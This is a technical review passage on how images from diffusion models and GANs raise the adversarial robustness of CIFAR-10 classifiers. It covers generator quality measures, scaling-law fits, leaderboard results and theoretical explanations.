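| E2GAN | Classifier | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | Generator | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7 |
| NDA | Generator | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4 |
| DiffBigGAN | Generator | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4 |

DDPM, the only diffusion model here, is also the only generator whose images give better results than the real training set. FID poorly predicts how the other generators rank. WGAN-ALP has the worst FID of the seven but ranks third, while DiffBigGAN has a much better FID and ranks last.

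Sehwag and colleagues instead proposed a measure called ARC, which uses a discriminator trained to tell real images from generated ones. Without attacks, this task is too easy to be informative, since a ResNet-18 gets at least 98% right for every generator. They therefore let an attack alter the images within a radius ε and trained a new discriminator for each radius. As ε grows, accuracy falls towards the 50% expected from guessing, and it falls sooner when the two sets of images are closer together. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line. For DDPM, a very small radius makes the two sets nearly indistinguishable.

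ARC ranks all seven generators correctly, which is impressive, though seven is a small sample and the last three are within 1.3 points of each other. Differences in labelling also complicate the comparison. A 99%-accurate classifier labelled the images from DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN, whereas the other four generators generated images for chosen labels and may have produced more mismatches. FID would miss these errors. But ARC doesn't use labels either and still ranks the generators correctly, so mislabelling is probably not the main reason FID fails.

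The two groups got different results with StyleGAN images. Sehwag and colleagues added ten million of them to the original data and got 52.5% robust accuracy, slightly below the 53.1% they got without them. Gowal and colleagues gained 3.7 points from StyleGAN2. They tuned the mixing ratio separately for each generator, which may account for part of the difference.

Choosing individual images carefully seems to help less than choosing the right generator. Sehwag and colleagues used their discriminators to pick the 10 million most realistic of 15 million DDPM images, and this raised robust accuracy by an average of half a percentage point or less compared with picking images at random.

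The effect of filtering by classifier confidence, as in step 4, is harder to judge. It raised the FID of Rebuffi and colleagues' DDPM set from 3.28 to 6.84, presumably because it favours typical pictures over unusual ones. Gowal and colleagues describe an unfiltered DDPM set with an FID of 3.15, but the accuracies they report for networks trained on it are exactly the same as those of Rebuffi and colleagues. The accuracies may well come from the same runs, so they can't show whether the filter helped.

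### A better diffusion model

Two years later, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept the DeepMind pipeline almost unchanged but replaced the generator with a class-conditional version of EDM, the diffusion model of Karras and colleagues. EDM's CIFAR-10 images had an FID of 1.82, compared with 3.28 for DDPM, and each needed only 20 sampling steps. Generating five million images took about 11 hours on four A100 GPUs.

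For runs with one million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million and kept the top-scoring fifth of each class. For larger sets they kept everything. The mixing ratio was 0.3 with one million images and 0.2 with more. The other main settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were:

- TRADES with a weight of 5 on its second term, the 1/λ of Zhang and colleagues;
- ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255;
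- gradient descent with Nesterov momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and an initial learning rate of 0.2 on a cosine schedule;
- weight averaging with τ = 0.995;
- label smoothing of 0.1, which makes the training target slightly less certain than 100% for the correct class.

They left out CutMix and used only small random crops and horizontal flips.

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
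|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million | 1,600 | 92.27 | 67.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 70.21 | 38.69 |
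| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 75.22 | 42.67 |

The 70.69% on CIFAR-10 is 4.58 points above Gowal and colleagues' best result. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because both runs used the same network size and batch size and 2,000 epochs, and the earlier run had twice as many generated images. On CIFAR-100 the gain over Rebuffi and colleagues' best result was 8.03 points, but they used only a million images. With a million EDM images and half as many epochs, Wang and colleagues were still 4.05 points ahead. In these settings, their best networks also beat every RobustBench entry that used extra real data.

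These were the records in early 2023, and later work has surpassed them by scaling up. Work in this area still built on the same recipe in 2026. The recipe takes a lot of compute. At the reported speed of about ten minutes per epoch, the best CIFAR-10 run would take two weeks on eight A100s.

Clean accuracy rose about as much as robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network is 4.51 points more accurate on unmodified images than its DDPM predecessor, and the best CIFAR-100 network gained 11.66 points. According to the line that Li and colleagues fitted, a 4.51-point gain in clean accuracy should by itself raise accuracy on shifted images by about 4.2 points. Only a larger gain would suggest that generated images help with corruption in particular.

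### Amount, quality and labels

Wang and colleagues then varied one factor at a time on CIFAR-10, mostly using a WideResNet-28-10, a million images and 400 epochs. Five repeats of this baseline gave a robust accuracy of 63.35% with a standard deviation of 0.12, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points between single runs mean little.

The number of generated images has a large effect at first. In the table, the best clean accuracy is the highest reached at any point in training, while the best robust accuracy comes from the checkpoint chosen using the held-back images. "Last" refers to the end of training.

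| Generated images | Clean, best (%) | Robust, best (%) | Robust, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 86.15 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 88.20 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 89.71 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 90.76 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 91.13 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 10 million | 91.25 | 64.19 | 64.28 |
| 50 million | 91.24 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Without generated images, the network loses nine points between its best epoch and its last. With 500,000 generated images, this drop disappears, and adding more brings only small gains. Wang and colleagues attribute these limited gains to the network being too small to use more data.

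The length of the runs could more simply explain part of the plateau. A run of 400 epochs at a mixing ratio of 0.3 uses only about 14 million generated images, counting repeats. A network given 50 million images therefore never trains on most of them, so the last row doesn't measure the effect of training on all 50 million.

Longer runs support this reading. With 20 million images, a larger batch and a mixing ratio of 0.2, robust accuracy at the end of training rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 65.63% after 800 and 67.30% after 2,400. The network was the same size throughout, so it still had room to improve after 400 epochs. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

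Wang and colleagues varied image quality by changing the number of sampling steps. Five steps gave poor images, with an FID of 35.5, but training on them still raised robust accuracy to 57.78%, from 54.37% without generated images. Ten steps gave an FID of 2.48 and robust accuracy of 62.81%. Twenty steps gave the best results, with an FID of 1.82 and robust accuracy of 63.35%. With more steps, the FID got slightly worse and robust accuracy fell by up to 0.3 points.

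They also took an older diffusion model and changed only the sampling method, keeping the generation time about the same. The FID fell from 10.06 to 2.98, and robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.46%. FID therefore works reasonably well for comparing versions of one diffusion model, though it failed to rank different types of generator.

How generated images get their labels affects accuracy in a way that FID does not capture. At 20 steps, class-conditional images gave a clean accuracy of 91.12% and a robust accuracy of 63.35%. Unconditional images labelled by a 96%-accurate classifier gave 89.76% and 62.45%. The conditional images' slightly better FID can't fully explain this gap, because conditional images made with only ten steps had a worse FID than the unconditional ones (2.48 against 1.96) and still gave higher clean and robust accuracy.

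The labels do not need to be perfect, however. Gowal and colleagues had earlier labelled their DDPM images with a classifier that was 74.47% accurate. The smaller WideResNet still reached a robust accuracy of 58.15%, compared with 60.73% with the better labels. The larger one dropped further, from 63.58% to 59.83%.

The exact mixing ratio matters less. With a million EDM images, a ratio of 0.3 gave the best clean and robust accuracy, and generated images alone again beat original images alone. With five million images, a ratio of 0.2 beat 0.3 in all three settings that Wang and colleagues tried, but by at most 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

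CutMix had helped Rebuffi and colleagues, but it lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81% in experiments by Wang and colleagues, who also tried four other augmentation methods. None of them beat plain crops and flips under attack. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benefit depends on implementation details.

Generated images also change the effect of the TRADES weight. With a million EDM images, raising the weight from 2 to 5 still had the usual effect, increasing robust accuracy by 1.0 point and reducing clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Raising it further to 8 reduced clean accuracy by another 0.9 points without improving robust accuracy.

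## How robust accuracy grows with the number and quality of generated images

When Wang and colleagues trained for 400 epochs, robust accuracy rose little beyond a million generated images, but it kept improving in longer runs. It was therefore unclear whether the number of images, their quality, or the size of the network limited accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) varied all three across more than 200 training runs and fitted a formula to the results.

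### A formula that includes image quality

The images came from seven sources. Five were the EDM diffusion model run with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 sampling steps; fewer steps give worse images. The other two were PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models, and a diffusion model with discriminator guidance (DG), in which a network trained to spot generated images steers the sampling. The classifiers were eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters. Each was trained on 5 to 100 million generated images and no original ones, with the same TRADES settings that Wang and colleagues used.

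The fitted formula predicts the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test set. Written in terms of FID, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

N is the number of network parameters and D is the number of training images. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16 (this ε is unrelated to the perturbation radius).

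The first term is the loss that a larger network can remove. Doubling the number of parameters cuts it by about 15%. The second term is the loss that more images can remove, and doubling the number of images also cuts it by about 15%. The third term is the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become.

A higher FID, which means worse images, raises the floor because ε is positive. It also shrinks the second term because ζ is negative, so adding images helps less. According to the formula, going from 5 to 30 million images lowers the loss by 0.07 with the best source but by only 0.04 with six-step EDM images.

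For a network with 316 million parameters and 100 million DG images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, so the floor makes up more than three quarters of the predicted loss. Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy with the linear formula accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, which gives 71% here. Doubling the images to 200 million would add only about 1.2 points. These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack and tend to be about a point higher than accuracies under AutoAttack.

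The table lists each source's FID and the highest accuracy the formula allows for it, calculated from the floor and the same straight line.

| Source | Sampling steps | FID | Floor of the loss | Implied ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | – | – |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 0.74 | 70 |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 0.67 | 76 |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 0.59 | 82 |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 0.57 | 83 |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 83 |
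| DG | 20 | 1.65 | 0.56 | 84 |
| Hypothetical perfect source | – | 0 | 0.48 | 90 |

The five-step row is blank because the formula fits those images poorly. It predicted the losses well for two sources left out of the fit, six-step EDM and PFGM++. However, the effect of FID in the formula was estimated from three versions of EDM that differ only in their number of sampling steps. Since FID is a poor way to compare different types of generator, the formula may not hold for other types, such as GANs.

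The formula also can't separate the effect of new images from the effect of longer training. Each run used almost every image only once, so runs with more images were also longer.

### Spending the same computation better

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so it matters how a team divides it between a larger network and more images. According to the formula, if the images are good, both should increase at nearly the same rate. In a separate fit for five-step EDM images, most of the extra computation went to the network, because more images of such poor quality add little.

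By this standard, Wang and colleagues' record-setting network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.25% to 93.11%.

Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. One in eight was a CIFAR-10 original, and the rest came from a set of 300 million distinct generated images. The network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, 3.0 points above the previous record-holder, and 93.68% clean accuracy, only 0.4 points above it.

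Another network trained on 300 million generated images and no original ones. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, slightly better than Wang and colleagues' network on both. Original images therefore aren't essential for training the classifier if the generated ones are good enough, although the generators learned from the originals.

### The predicted ceiling and the human check

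The 90% ceiling assumes a perfect image source and unlimited images and network size. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90% and estimated that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with perfect images. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics cards. Their record run used a little over 10²¹ operations.

The ceiling is a long extrapolation, since the best network they trained is 16 points below it and no image source had an FID under 1.65. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48 for perfect images. With the same straight line, that floor gives a ceiling of about 87%.

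To find out why accuracy might stop short of 100%, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

On average, the people labeled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labeled 44% correctly. Each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones. If people labeled all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

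The researchers classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the attacked image no longer clearly showed its labelled class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%, and the estimate for people would be 96.46%.

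This is decent evidence that a radius of 8/255 is large enough to change what some of these tiny photographs show. It is weaker evidence for a ceiling of exactly 90%, because three raters from one laboratory are a very small sample and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attack also targeted the network, so the study did not measure how well people would withstand an attack designed to fool them. The close match between 90.46% and the formula's ceiling could easily be partly luck.

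### Higher accuracy from the same images

Later gains came without better generated images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released but replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into small patches and learns how they relate to one another. Transformers usually overfit small datasets, which is why WideResNets had dominated CIFAR-10.

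| Network | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The transformer in the last row is 1.26 points above the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues. Both networks processed about 500 million images during training, but the transformer had only a sixth as many distinct generated images, with a slightly worse FID, and used each one about eight times. Repeating images clearly still helps at this scale, and a formula fitted only to WideResNets is weak evidence of what another architecture can do.

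Wu and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, from gradient descent with momentum to Lion. That change raised a WideResNet-28-10 only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so it doesn't explain the gain by itself. They also lowered the TRADES weight from 5 to 3, which accounts for about a point of ViT-B/2's clean accuracy and 0.3 points of its robust accuracy.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, got more out of the diffusion model itself. To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model has to build up internal features that describe what the picture shows. Their method trains the classifier to form similar features:

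1. Add a little noise to the clean training image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model and record the activity in the middle of that network.
2. Pass the attacked version of the same image through the classifier and record its features just before the final classification layer.
3. Use a small trainable network, the projection head, to convert the classifier's features into the same form as the diffusion model's.
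4. Reward the classifier when the two sets of features point in similar directions.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{AT} - \lambda \cos\big(g(h(\hat{x})),\, r(x_t)\big)$$

Here L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, h(x̂) is the classifier's features for the attacked image, g is the projection head, and r(x_t) is the diffusion model's features for the noisy image. The weight λ is 1.2. On CIFAR-10, training takes about 4% longer, and the trained classifier runs at normal speed because it no longer needs the diffusion model.

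With 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, the method raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B/2 from 71.31% to 72.03%, though this was not a record. With a million images, a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with alignment reached 64.09%, about the same as the 63.96% it reached after 800 epochs without alignment.

The effect of alignment depends on which features are used as the target. Huang and colleagues trained the encoder of the same diffusion network to classify noisy images instead of generating images, then used its features as the target. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% without alignment. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator trained on outside data, gave a small gain, to 63.60%.

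On CIFAR-100, with a million generated images, alignment raised ViT-B/2's robust accuracy from 36.52% to 37.43% and its clean accuracy from 68.53% to 69.95%.

### The leaderboard

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy. It did not list the networks of Wu and colleagues or Huang and colleagues, including the 74.97% transformer, which scored higher than the official leader. The second-ranked entry was the leading network with an operation called MeanSparse added after training. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, slightly below the original network.

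All top ten entries use generated images. The best entry that uses neither generated images nor extra photographs has a robust accuracy of 58.09%, 15.6 points below the leader, but it also uses a smaller network.

### Clean accuracy rises too

The next table shows CIFAR-10 results for 0 to 50 million generated images, with and without feature alignment. Huang and colleagues took some of the results without alignment from earlier papers, so the networks and training lengths differ between rows.

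| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Clean, aligned (%) | Robust, aligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.62 | 55.27 | 89.18 | 57.71 |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 92.32 | 64.09 |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 | 93.17 | 67.86 |
| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 500 | 92.21 | 66.41 | 93.26 | 67.68 |
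| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 | – | – |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 | 95.13 | 72.03 |

Most of the gain in clean accuracy comes with the first million images. After that, robust accuracy rises faster than clean accuracy. Going from 1 to 20 million images with the same WideResNet added 4.0 points of robust accuracy and 1.3 points of clean accuracy, though the 20-million-image run was also six times as long. Feature alignment, by contrast, adds more clean accuracy than robust accuracy in every row except the transformer with 20 million images.

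On RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images has 8.0 points higher clean accuracy and 13.6 points higher robust accuracy than one trained with none. Some of the gain comes from other improvements to the training recipe between 2020 and 2023.

Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by changing only the share of generated images in each batch. They trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs and tested it with a 40-step PGD attack. With original images alone, clean accuracy was 77.16% and accuracy under attack was 56.85%. With 90% generated images, they were 94.40% and 73.77%, so both rose by about 17 points. These gains probably overstate the benefit, because the team tested the final weights instead of the best ones, and robust overfitting does the most damage when training uses only original images.

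The rise in clean accuracy should also improve accuracy on corrupted images. Li and colleagues' trend line predicts that the WideResNet-70-16's 8.0-point gain in clean accuracy brings a gain of about 7.5 points in shifted accuracy. For the best transformer, which has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, the line predicts a shifted accuracy of about 77%, still 6 points below CARD-Deck, the ensemble built to withstand corruption.

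These are only predictions. None of the three papers reports corruption accuracy, and RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C leaderboard doesn't include any of their networks.

Huang and colleagues also tested the networks in the table with ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall size of a change instead of the change to each colour value. None of the networks had trained against these attacks, so this is the closest thing to a test on unfamiliar changes. Going from 1 to 20 million images raised the WideResNet-28-10's accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 66.70% to 70.25%, nearly as large a gain as under the attack used in training. The WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million images was 3.4 points better than the smaller network under the training attack, but scored only 69.78% under ℓ2 attack. Higher robust accuracy therefore doesn't always carry over, even to another kind of small, deliberate change.

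## Why generated images raise robust accuracy

A good generator trained only on CIFAR-10 raises robust accuracy as much as extra photographs do, even though its images, unlike the photographs, can't add new information about the classes. The explanations for this gain overlap, and some explain less than they seem to. Each also affects whether we should expect the benefit to extend to fog, blur and noise.

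### Robust classifiers need more examples

Learning to resist attacks takes more examples than learning to classify clean images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a very simple kind of data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of d numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g$$

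Here θ* is the average example of class +1, with length √d, and g is Gaussian noise. The classifier learns a weight for each number in x and predicts the sign of the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩. An attack that may change each number by up to ε can lower the correct class's score by up to ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

Suppose that d is 10,000, every entry of θ* is 1 or −1, σ is 5, and the weights are w = yx, computed from a single training example. Each weight then contains a signal of size 1 and noise of typical size 5. Over 10,000 entries, the signals add up to a score of about 10,000 for the correct class, while the noise in the score has a standard deviation of about 2,550, so mistakes on clean data are very rare.

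If an attack can change each entry by up to 0.25, it can lower the score by slightly more than 10,000, because the average size of a weight is about 4.1, mostly due to noise. That cancels the signal, and the classifier gets about half of the attacked examples wrong. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in the weights. The attack can then remove only about 5,400 of the 10,000, and mistakes become rare again.

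With n examples, the noise in each weight is σ/√n, and the classifier withstands the attack once εσ/√n falls below roughly 1. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^{1/4}, a noise level at which one example is still enough for clean data. This gives

$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \propto \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

They also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected error under attack is close to one half, about the same as guessing.

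Real images gave similar results. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified nearly all attacked training images and about 87% of clean test images, but only 47% of attacked test images. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on clean images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy on attacked images did.

However, the need for extra data depends on the kind of image. In a second model, every number is +1 or −1, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of handwritten digits. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one training example is again enough. Adding such a rounding layer helped on handwritten digits but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

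Sehwag and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by treating images from a StyleGAN generator as the real data. They trained a ResNet-18 on between 2,000 and 10 million of these images and tested it on new ones. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both kept rising as the training set grew. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, but this loss also shrank, and it almost vanished when the task was only to tell cars from trucks. These tests used a weak four-step attack, so the accuracies under attack are probably too high, but that doesn't affect the clean accuracies.

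In the toy model, more examples make the weights less noisy, which also makes the score less sensitive to random noise in a test image. This explanation therefore implies some benefit on noisy images, but less on images with fog or blur, which change the signal itself in ways that clean examples don't reveal.

### What a generator can add

The proof by Schmidt and colleagues is also a problem for this explanation. Their lower limit applies to every procedure that turns n examples into a classifier, including one that first trains a generator on those examples. In the worked example, if one fitted a Gaussian to the four training examples and sampled a million new ones, their average would be almost exactly that of the original four, so the classifier would gain nothing. The need for data explains why extra photographs help, but generated images can help only if the generator learns more from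 the original images than adversarial training does.

Generated images help partly because most of the extra examples don't need human labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that, for a mixture of Gaussians, unlabelled examples can make robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning. An ordinary classifier can be trained on a few labelled examples and then used to label the rest. But the unlabelled examples in this proof come from the real distribution.

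In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) study a setting closer to training with data from a generator. For linear and logistic models, they split the remaining error under attack into two main parts. One comes from wrong labels on generated examples, and the other comes from differences between generated and real examples.

In ordinary training, their analysis gives no gain from labelling new examples with a classifier and then training on them. With unlimited examples, the new model simply reproduces the classifier that made the labels, including its errors. Adversarial training is different because the best robust model also depends on how the images themselves vary. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, it is

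$$\theta_\varepsilon = (I + \lambda_\varepsilon \Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

where θ₀ is the best model for clean data, Σ is the covariance of the inputs and λ_ε is a positive number that depends on the attack. In a direction where inputs vary little, a small attack can imitate a real difference between them, so the robust model relies less on that direction. Learning θ₀ requires labels, but learning Σ requires only images.

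This helps only if the generator's estimate of Σ is better than adversarial training's own. Xing and colleagues argue that it can be, if the generator uses information that adversarial training can't easily use, such as a correct assumption about the form of the distribution. Their theorems don't cover diffusion models, though a diffusion network's design may well include useful assumptions about natural images. The main theorem also assumes that the generator is independent of the labelled training data, which is untrue of the CIFAR-10 generators. Xing's later *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* extended the analysis to two-layer networks.

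Sehwag and colleagues also found that generated images helped adversarial training more than ordinary training. A ResNet-18 trained without attacks on a million DDPM images alone reached 94.8% clean accuracy, about the same as with real CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training on the same kind of data gave robust accuracy 4.4 points higher than adversarial training on the real images.

For corrupted images, it matters which Σ the network learns. Fog lowers contrast and blur removes fine detail, so both change how images vary. A generator trained on clean photographs gives a better estimate of how clean photographs vary, but that estimate could be wrong for foggy ones.

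### Less overfitting

Generated images may also raise robust accuracy by stopping the classifier from memorising its training set. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found robust overfitting on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. This was surprising because very large networks can usually train indefinitely without doing worse on clean test images. They tried several standard remedies, including regularisation and data augmentation, but none alone was significantly better than stopping training early.

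*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports that robust overfitting appears when the perturbation radius ε is large and is absent when it is small. This fits the formula of Schmidt and colleagues, in which the number of examples needed grows with ε², so a dataset large enough for a weak attack can be too small for a strong one.

Wang and colleagues showed that generated images remove robust overfitting, but this accounts for only part of the benefit. At the end of training, their network with a million generated images had robust accuracy 18.2 points higher than the network with none. About half of that gap came from avoiding the drop in robust accuracy late in training. The other half came from a higher peak, which early stopping already preserves. Most papers report results from the best point in training, so the gains in their tables come mostly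 from the higher peak.

Generated images also help when robust accuracy does not fall late in training. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added them to certified training. Their networks have a built-in limit on how fast the outputs can change as the input changes, so one can prove for some images that no change within a given radius alters the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with such a proof. It is usually much lower than accuracy against known attacks, but no future attack within that radius can reduce it.

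Altstidl and colleagues trained networks with 1, 5 or 10 million of the EDM images that Wang and colleagues released, using a mixing ratio of 0.3. Certified accuracy rose for all four network designs, by up to 5.28 points on CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting was not a factor, because the best and last epochs differed by less than half a point on average.

Instead, the gain was related to the generalisation gap, here the clean accuracy on training images minus that on test images. Generated images nearly closed this gap, and networks that started with a larger gap gained more. The clearest case is the comparison of SortNet, one of the four designs, with and without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting.

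| SortNet, 3,000 epochs | Gap without generated images (points) | Certified accuracy without generated images (%) | Best certified accuracy with them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 4.16 | 39.72 | 41.32 |
| Without dropout | 12.89 | 37.44 | 41.71 |

Dropout helps when the network trains only on real images but is slightly harmful when generated images are added. This would be expected if generated images serve the same purpose as dropout and work better. The number of generated images made little difference, while longer training helped most networks.

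The gain varied with network design. Altstidl and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of their largest LOT network from 64.39% to 69.05% and its clean accuracy from 76.62% to 81.42%. For SortNet without dropout, trained for 6,000 epochs, certified accuracy rose from 36.50% to 41.78% while clean accuracy stayed at about 54.8%, so the gain came mostly from greater robustness on images it already classified correctly.

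If accuracy on corrupted images follows clean accuracy, the LOT network should do noticeably better in fog, but SortNet should not. Likewise, in adversarial training, less overfitting to clean photographs should help with corrupted ones to the extent that it raises clean accuracy, which, as SortNet shows, it doesn't always do.

### How good the images have to be

Gowal and colleagues asked what a generator must do for training on its images to work as well as training on unlimited real ones. They identified four conditions:

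- **Accurate labels:** the classifier that labels the generated images is right about every realistic image.
- **Matching distribution:** generated images follow the same distribution as real ones.
- **No accidental attacks:** the generator never produces an unrealistic image that lies within the perturbation radius of a realistic one and fools the labelling classifier.
- **Coverage:** every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

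Accurate labels and a matching distribution are sufficient for a network of limited size. If the network's size is unlimited, coverage and the absence of accidental attacks can replace the matching distribution, because the network can learn to classify realistic images correctly and fit the unrealistic ones separately. A smaller network has to split its capacity between the two, so unrealistic images do more harm.

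One experiment tested the effect of network size, using BigGAN images in place of real ones. In the training data, 99% of the images were random blurs and 1% came from BigGAN. When that 1% covered all ten classes, the large WideResNet-70-16's robust accuracy was 17.37 points higher than a ResNet-18's.

Gowal and colleagues used a very simple generator, a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the 5,000 training images of each class, and sampled 100,000 new images per class. The samples are extremely blurry, with an FID of 117.62. When these images made up one fifth of each batch, robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images rose from 54.44% to 55.37%.

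That gain is small, and the baseline varied by about 0.39 points across ten repeats. But every mixing ratio between 0.5 and 0.9 gave some improvement, so the gain is probably real. Xing and colleagues offer a bias-variance explanation. A few poor examples can reduce the random error from a small dataset by more than they bias the result. With many, the added bias outweighs that reduction, which fits the finding that these images helped only when they made up a minority of the batch.

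Gowal and colleagues think that useful images must be varied and different from the training set. In an earlier workshop paper, *Doing More with Less*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) applied a version of their nearest-neighbour test to mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and to photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. For mixup, 96% of the nearest neighbours were training images, compared with 22% for DDPM images and 30% for the photographs. Mixup therefore adds little that the classifier has not already seen.

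This can't be the full explanation, because CutMix also only recombines training images. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, it raised robust accuracy by about 3 points, twice as much as BigGAN images did.

Sehwag and colleagues turned the idea of a matching distribution into a bound. They measured the robustness of a classifier h by the average distance from an image to the nearest point that h gets wrong:

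$$\mathrm{Rob}(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x', x)\Big]$$

If D is the distribution of real images and D̃ the distribution of generated ones, with the same share of each class, then

$$|\mathrm{Rob}(h, \tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, D)| \le \mathrm{cwd}(D, \tilde D)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance achievable by pairing real images with generated images of the same class. The proof uses a path from a real image to its generated partner and then to the partner's nearest mistake. The real image's nearest mistake can't be farther away than the length of this path. The same argument works with the real and generated images swapped.

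A classifier trained on generated images therefore loses accuracy on real images for two reasons. The first is the generalisation gap, which comes from having too few training examples and which a generator can shrink by supplying millions more. The second is the difference between generated and real images, which lowers accuracy by at most the distance in the bound. Generated images help when they reduce the first loss by more than the second adds.

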